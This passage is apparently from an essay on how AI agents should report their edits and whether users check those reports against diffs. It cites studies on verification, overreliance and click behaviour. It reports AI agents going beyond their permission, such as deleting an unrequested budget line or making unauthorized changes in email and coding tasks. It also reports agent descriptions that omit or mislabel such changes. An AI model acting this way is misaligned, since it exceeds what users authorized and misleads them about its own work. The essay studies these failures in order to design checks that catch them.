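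### Sorting the budget's changes

The request was to change Catering to 2,050 and update the total. The matching rule would label all four changes correctly without a model. "Catering" appears only in c1 and "total" only in c4, so the rule would label those two as requested. Nothing in the request matches insurance or printing, so it would label c2 and c3 as unrequested.

However, a request can cover a change without covering the new value. If the agent had set Catering to 2,500, c1 would still match the request by name, and the program would have to compare the amounts to find the mistake. The total is harder to check, because the user asked for it to be updated but gave no figure. The new total also reflects the changes to insurance and printing, so the program could label c4 "requested, but also affected by two other changes".

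Users can also mention an item without asking for it to be changed. If a user writes "Update Catering but leave Printing alone", a simple matching rule would match the word "Printing" and label the cut to printing as requested, although the user had forbidden it.

A request can imply some changes without stating them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests whether agents keep to what the user authorized in email, calendar and ticket tasks. The test allows an agent to mark a message as read if the agent also replied to it, but not to add a comment to a related support ticket. Three people judged 106 of the agents' actions and reached no clear majority on 28. On the other 78, the majority agreed with the test's verdict in 72 cases and was more permissive in six.

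Software therefore needs a third label for changes that the request may or may not cover. For example, "Tidy up this budget" could arguably include removing a line, but neither a program nor a person can tell from the wording alone.

### Should unrequested changes always come first?

Users already expect the changes they asked for, so they learn more from the ones they didn't ask for. A check that looks only at the requested result can miss most of the damage. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), three models made 20 damaging changes on one task involving workplace records. Eighteen of these changes left the field named in the task untouched and altered something else, such as a description or a plan. The test's original check passed all 18, but a diff of the whole state caught them.

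Unrequested changes are common enough to matter. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, made at least one unauthorized change in 15.2 percent of all runs and in 12.8 percent of runs that achieved the user's goal. Many of these changes came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question before acting. On the clearer requests, 4.1 percent of successful runs included an unauthorized change.

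The unauthorized changes were also few enough to list. The 337 affected runs contained 421 of them, or one or two each, so putting them first would add a sentence or two to most of those runs' descriptions.

Text editing could produce many more unrequested changes. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) asked models to improve the same passages of scientific abstracts that people had edited, some as short as a phrase. The models often changed other sentences too. An explicit instruction to stay within the passage reduced this but didn't stop it. If an agent rewords sixty sentences that nobody asked it to touch, listing them all first would make the other changes hard to find. Fixed rules could sort the unrequested changes, putting deletions and changed amounts ahead of rewording.

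The more serious risk is a wrong label. If a model classifies removing insurance as part of "update the total", the description may list the removal under "Changes you asked for", where the user is least likely to look closely. Mislabeling the removal this way is worse than leaving the list unsorted. The opposite mistake, listing the new catering figure as unrequested, is only a nuisance.

Results from Shoaib and colleagues suggest a way to reduce the risk. On the 48 harder requests, a model selected 73 changes that also had a literal match, and 71 of them were correct. Of the 130 changes selected without a literal match, only 31 were correct. A program could therefore label changes "requested" only if they pass both tests, and list the rest under "not clearly requested". Some requested changes would end up in the second group, but few unrequested changes would end up in the first.

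Even a description that lists changes in the right order can falsely reassure the user about the changes they requested. In one task in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, the agent has to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but she has sent two with that subject. If the agent picks one without asking, the diff shows a forwarded "Q3 Plan" email, as requested, even if it is the wrong one. The description should therefore include enough detail to identify the email, such as when Alice sent it.

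Users can make the comparison easier by stating the limits of a request. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code pairs of tasks that were identical except that one version spelled out what the agent was allowed to do. The agent exceeded its permission in 17.1 percent of runs without that statement and in none with it. An instruction such as "Change Catering and the total, and nothing else" might have kept the agent from removing the insurance line. If the agent removed it anyway, there would be clear grounds for the program to label c2 as unrequested.

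## Do readers check the description against the diff?

Even a well-sorted description can contain mistakes. A link from a sentence to its change record helps only if the user looks at the record and notices the mismatch. Researchers have tested whether people do both, but mostly with summaries and answers to questions rather than descriptions of changes.

### Faster checking, but no more errors found

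SymGen has a program fill in the numbers in a text and links each number to its place in the data. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested whether these links help people find errors. They recruited 60 people online and gave each four summaries of basketball games, next to the tables of statistics. In two of the summaries, pointing at a number brought up a label and highlighted the matching entry in the table. The other two had no links.

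Each summary had a 50 percent chance of containing one planted error, a number that was off by at most two. Participants had to decide whether the summary agreed with the table, and the researchers rewarded correct answers.

| Average | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per summary | 2.50 | 1.98 |
| Ease of deciding (1 to 5) | 3.63 | 4.14 |
| Confidence in the answer (1 to 5) | 4.44 | 4.63 |

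With links, participants took 20 percent less time and found the task 14 percent easier. Their confidence rose by a little under 5 percent, but they were no more likely to find the errors.

A practice example, in which the text gave the player Stephen Curry 38 points when he had scored 37, suggests why. Pointing at the 38 showed that it was his team's three-point shooting percentage. Without the link, a reader would have to find Curry in a table with hundreds of entries, but would then see the 37. The link removes the need to search, but the reader has to notice the mismatch either way.

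The experiment may understate the value of links, because everyone in it had instructions and a reward for checking. Someone reading an agent's message at work has neither, and may check a figure only if it takes just a few seconds. With only about 120 judgments in each condition, the experiment could also easily have missed a difference of several percentage points.

The rise in confidence is also small, but the participants' accuracy didn't justify it. If the agent's message about the event budget had links, a user could follow the ones for catering and the total, find both correct and feel sure about the whole budget without learning that the insurance line is gone. None of the planted errors was an omission, so the experiment didn't test how well readers would spot one.

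### Seeing what a summary leaves out

A July 2026 experiment did include something close to omissions. In *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 18 people check summaries of collections of 60 articles each. Their software split every summary sentence into claims. A language model labeled each claim as supported, contradicted or lacking evidence, and the software highlighted the passages behind the label.

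All three versions of the software had these features and differed only in how they arranged the articles. The *linear* version, the baseline, listed them in a fixed order. The *source-guided* version placed articles on similar subjects close together on a large canvas and marked where the evidence for each summary sentence was. The *summary-guided* version put the most relevant articles nearest to the summary and arranged them from top to bottom in the order of the summary's sentences. Participants used all three versions, with a different collection for each, and did ten tasks per version.

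| Average | Linear | Source-guided | Summary-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks correct, out of 10 | 6.33 | 8.61 | 8.61 |
| Minutes for all ten tasks | 12.25 | 10.68 | 8.24 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 5.64 | 6.24 | 6.31 |
| Mental demand | 4.11 | 2.83 | 2.17 |

More than half of the gain in accuracy came from two tasks, identifying the topics in the articles and estimating how many articles covered a given topic. On these, the share of correct answers rose by 56 to 78 percentage points.

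To notice what a summary has left out, readers first need to know what the sources contain. In an example from the paper, 26 of the 60 articles formed a cluster about science, and no summary sentence appeared near it on the canvas, so anyone looking could see that the summary had skipped the subject. Software could similarly show an agent's edits on a small map of the workbook, marking every changed cell and using a different color for changes the agent's description doesn't mention. Such a map might be useful for a workbook with twenty sheets, though it would be unnecessary for a five-line budget.

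The layouts made much less difference to the three tasks that most resemble checking a sentence against a change record, such as finding the claim that the articles contradicted. Perhaps there was little left to improve, since every version already labeled contradicted claims. When participants had to select all the articles that a sentence's label was based on, the summary-guided layout made them more confident than the list did, but no more accurate. SymGen's links also made participants more confident but no more accurate.

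### How often people open the source

The participants in both experiments were there to check, but people seldom check when nobody asks them to. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18 percent of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a model-written summary with links to its sources. People clicked a cited source in about 1 percent of their visits to pages with an Overview.

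People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits to pages with an overview and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They stopped browsing altogether after 26 percent of visits with an overview and 16 percent without. The differences remained after the researchers controlled for the length and wording of the search, but this doesn't prove that the overviews caused them. People may need fewer clicks for the kinds of question that produce an overview.

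People who are asked to judge an answer may not open its sources. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to assess the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning the references. The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but pointed at only about 22 percent of them and clicked on about 12 percent. They mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, even for systems with poor references. People may check changes to their own budget more often, because they have more at stake than in most web searches.

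In a survey of 1,000 US AI users reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), 94.7 percent said they verified chatbots' answers at least some of the time, though not always. This doesn't necessarily contradict the click rates, because someone who checks one answer in fifty also verifies some of the time, and many people check by searching elsewhere. In interviews, one person said they would click on a source, but probably not if they were in a rush.

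The people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred to see an excerpt from the source within the answer because this takes less effort than following a link. Unlike a cited web page, which may be thousands of words long, change record c3 is just a name and two numbers, so the software can print it in full, as "Printing: 220 → 200", directly under the sentence. A rewritten contract clause would take up more room, and the user might still have to click to see it.

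Marks of reliability are riskier. One interviewee took a high-confidence label to mean "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". A check mark beside an agent's sentence could have the same effect.

### Why a fluent explanation can make things worse

*Overreliance* means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 308 people each answered eight factual questions with help from an AI system that was wrong half the time. Some of the system's answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither. The table covers the system's wrong answers.

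| What came with the wrong answer | Participants who accepted it | Average confidence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 4.92 |
| An explanation | 82.8% | 5.47 |
| Sources | 68.2% | 5.43 |
| Both | 76.9% | 5.61 |

An explanation made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped people reject wrong answers, but about two thirds still accepted the wrong answer, and the sources also made people more confident. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the benefit. The acceptance rates are high partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.

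Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When the system was wrong, people who opened at least one source still got most answers wrong, but they were right more often than people who had sources but opened none (37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent). More careful people may be more likely to open sources, so the sources may not account for the whole difference.

Explanations also discouraged questions. When a wrong answer came without sources, 65 percent of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question if it had no explanation, but only 28 percent did if it had one. Similarly, a user may be less likely to ask what else changed after reading a fluent paragraph about catering and the total than after an agent replies "Done".

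But an explanation can also reveal an error. One wrong answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. People accepted 69.7 percent of wrong answers with contradictions like this, compared with 83.3 percent of those with consistent explanations. This is a good reason to include figures in a description. "Catering went up by 200 and the total went down by 130" is true, and it would make an attentive reader wonder what else had changed. The agent's original message had no figures, so nothing in it looked odd.

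### What developers corrected

Edits to generated text show which problems people bother to fix in real work. Xiao, Hata and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Pull Request Descriptions*, studied 18,256 pull requests from March to August 2023 in which GPT-4 had written part of the description through an early version of GitHub's Copilot for pull requests.

In the 17,177 pull requests that developers had accepted or closed, the researchers found later edits to Copilot's text in only 311, or 1.8 percent. The true share is probably higher, because they excluded cases in which a developer had Copilot write the text again. Developers may have left the other descriptions unedited because the text was good enough, or because nobody checked it.

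| What developers did to Copilot's text | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Deleted part of it | 22.9% |
| Reworded it | 20.8% |
| Removed a whole section | 17.4% |
| Replaced it with their own text | 14.7% |
| Rearranged it or chose another type of Copilot text | 12.3% |
| Added missed changes or context | 6.0% |

The remaining 5.8 percent turned out not to be real edits.

Many of these edits were matters of taste. Nearly half of the removed sections were poems Copilot had written about the changes. Other developers cut a sentence praising the change, and a few deleted the links to the diff. But some edits corrected inaccurate descriptions. One developer fixed the name of a setting, and another changed "unused methods" to "duplicate method definitions". A third crossed out the whole summary and wrote "Nope, you didn't get it this time".

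Additions were the rarest kind of edit, and some of them explained the purpose of a change rather than describing one Copilot had left out. Copilot may have omitted little, or developers may notice wrong text more easily than missing text. Xiao and colleagues didn't measure how many omissions remained in the unedited descriptions, so we can't tell from their data.

Developers are also unusually well placed to correct such text. In 2023, most of them would have written the code themselves and could spot a wrong name from memory. A person whose agent has edited a budget has no memory of the edits, and may not remember that printing used to cost 220.

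### Diff first or prose first?

If people rarely look past the first thing they see, the order of the description and the diff matters. One argument for showing the diff first is that the description influences what readers look for in the diff. Someone who has just read that the agent updated catering and the total will look for those two changes and may miss the others. If this is right, people who see the diff first should notice more of the changes that the description leaves out.

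Supporters of starting with prose reply that most people won't read a raw diff. A lay reader may give up on a list of 500 entries before reaching the insurance line, while a few readable sentences would at least tell them where to look. If they are right, people who see the prose first should understand more of what changed and open more of the relevant records.

Both predictions could be correct, because framing matters for readers who will look at both the prose and the diff, while skipping matters for those who may stop after the first screen.

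The best evidence on framing comes from a study of online shopping, *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), in which 278 people rated four Amazon products. They rated each product first from its description, again after seeing either an AI summary of customer reviews or some of the reviews themselves, and a third time after seeing the other. Sometimes the summary was positive and the reviews were negative, or the other way round.

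The AI summary influenced participants more when they saw it before the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, and when the two conflicted, participants' ratings were closer to the reviews. Participants also rated the reviews as more helpful, even when the summary had changed their opinion more, so people may not realize how much a summary has framed their view.

This result partly supports showing the diff first, since a summary influences readers less when they have already seen the material behind it. But it also suggests that a summary doesn't settle a reader's opinion permanently, because the reviews could still change it afterwards. The comparison with a diff is loose, since reviews are ordinary prose and forming an opinion of a camera is a different task from noticing a missing line. The experiment also showed everyone both sources, so it didn't test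 whether readers would skip one.

A summary's position on a search page seems to have only a small effect on readers' attitudes. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed mock search results on disputed health topics to 2,004 people. A summary at the top of the page shifted attitudes slightly more than one in the middle. When each type of summary was analyzed separately, the difference was clear only for those that warned of harm. Position had no detectable effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

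The low click rates are the best evidence that people skip things, but they concern citations, and none of those studies showed people a raw diff. Lay readers would plausibly skip one too, but this is an assumption. The click rates also suggest that readers may not open a diff if the prose comes first and the diff is behind a link.

A program could avoid some of the conflict by opening with a computed line, such as "4 changes: 1 line removed, 3 amounts changed". This line is as easy to read as prose, and the model doesn't write it. A user who read it would have reason to doubt a message that mentioned only two changes. For a short budget file, the program could show the whole diff beside the prose, and the order would matter less.

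Nobody appears to have compared the two orders with non-technical readers reviewing an agent's edits. Sabouri and colleagues observed people working with an agent in Excel, but eight participants are too few for such a comparison. The students who revised essays with labeled changes were looking at their own edits. A proper test would give people a file and an agent's message that leaves out a change, such as the lost insurance line, and count how many notice it under each order. The count would have to include people who never look at the diff, because leaving them out would hide the effect that supporters of showing the prose first predict.
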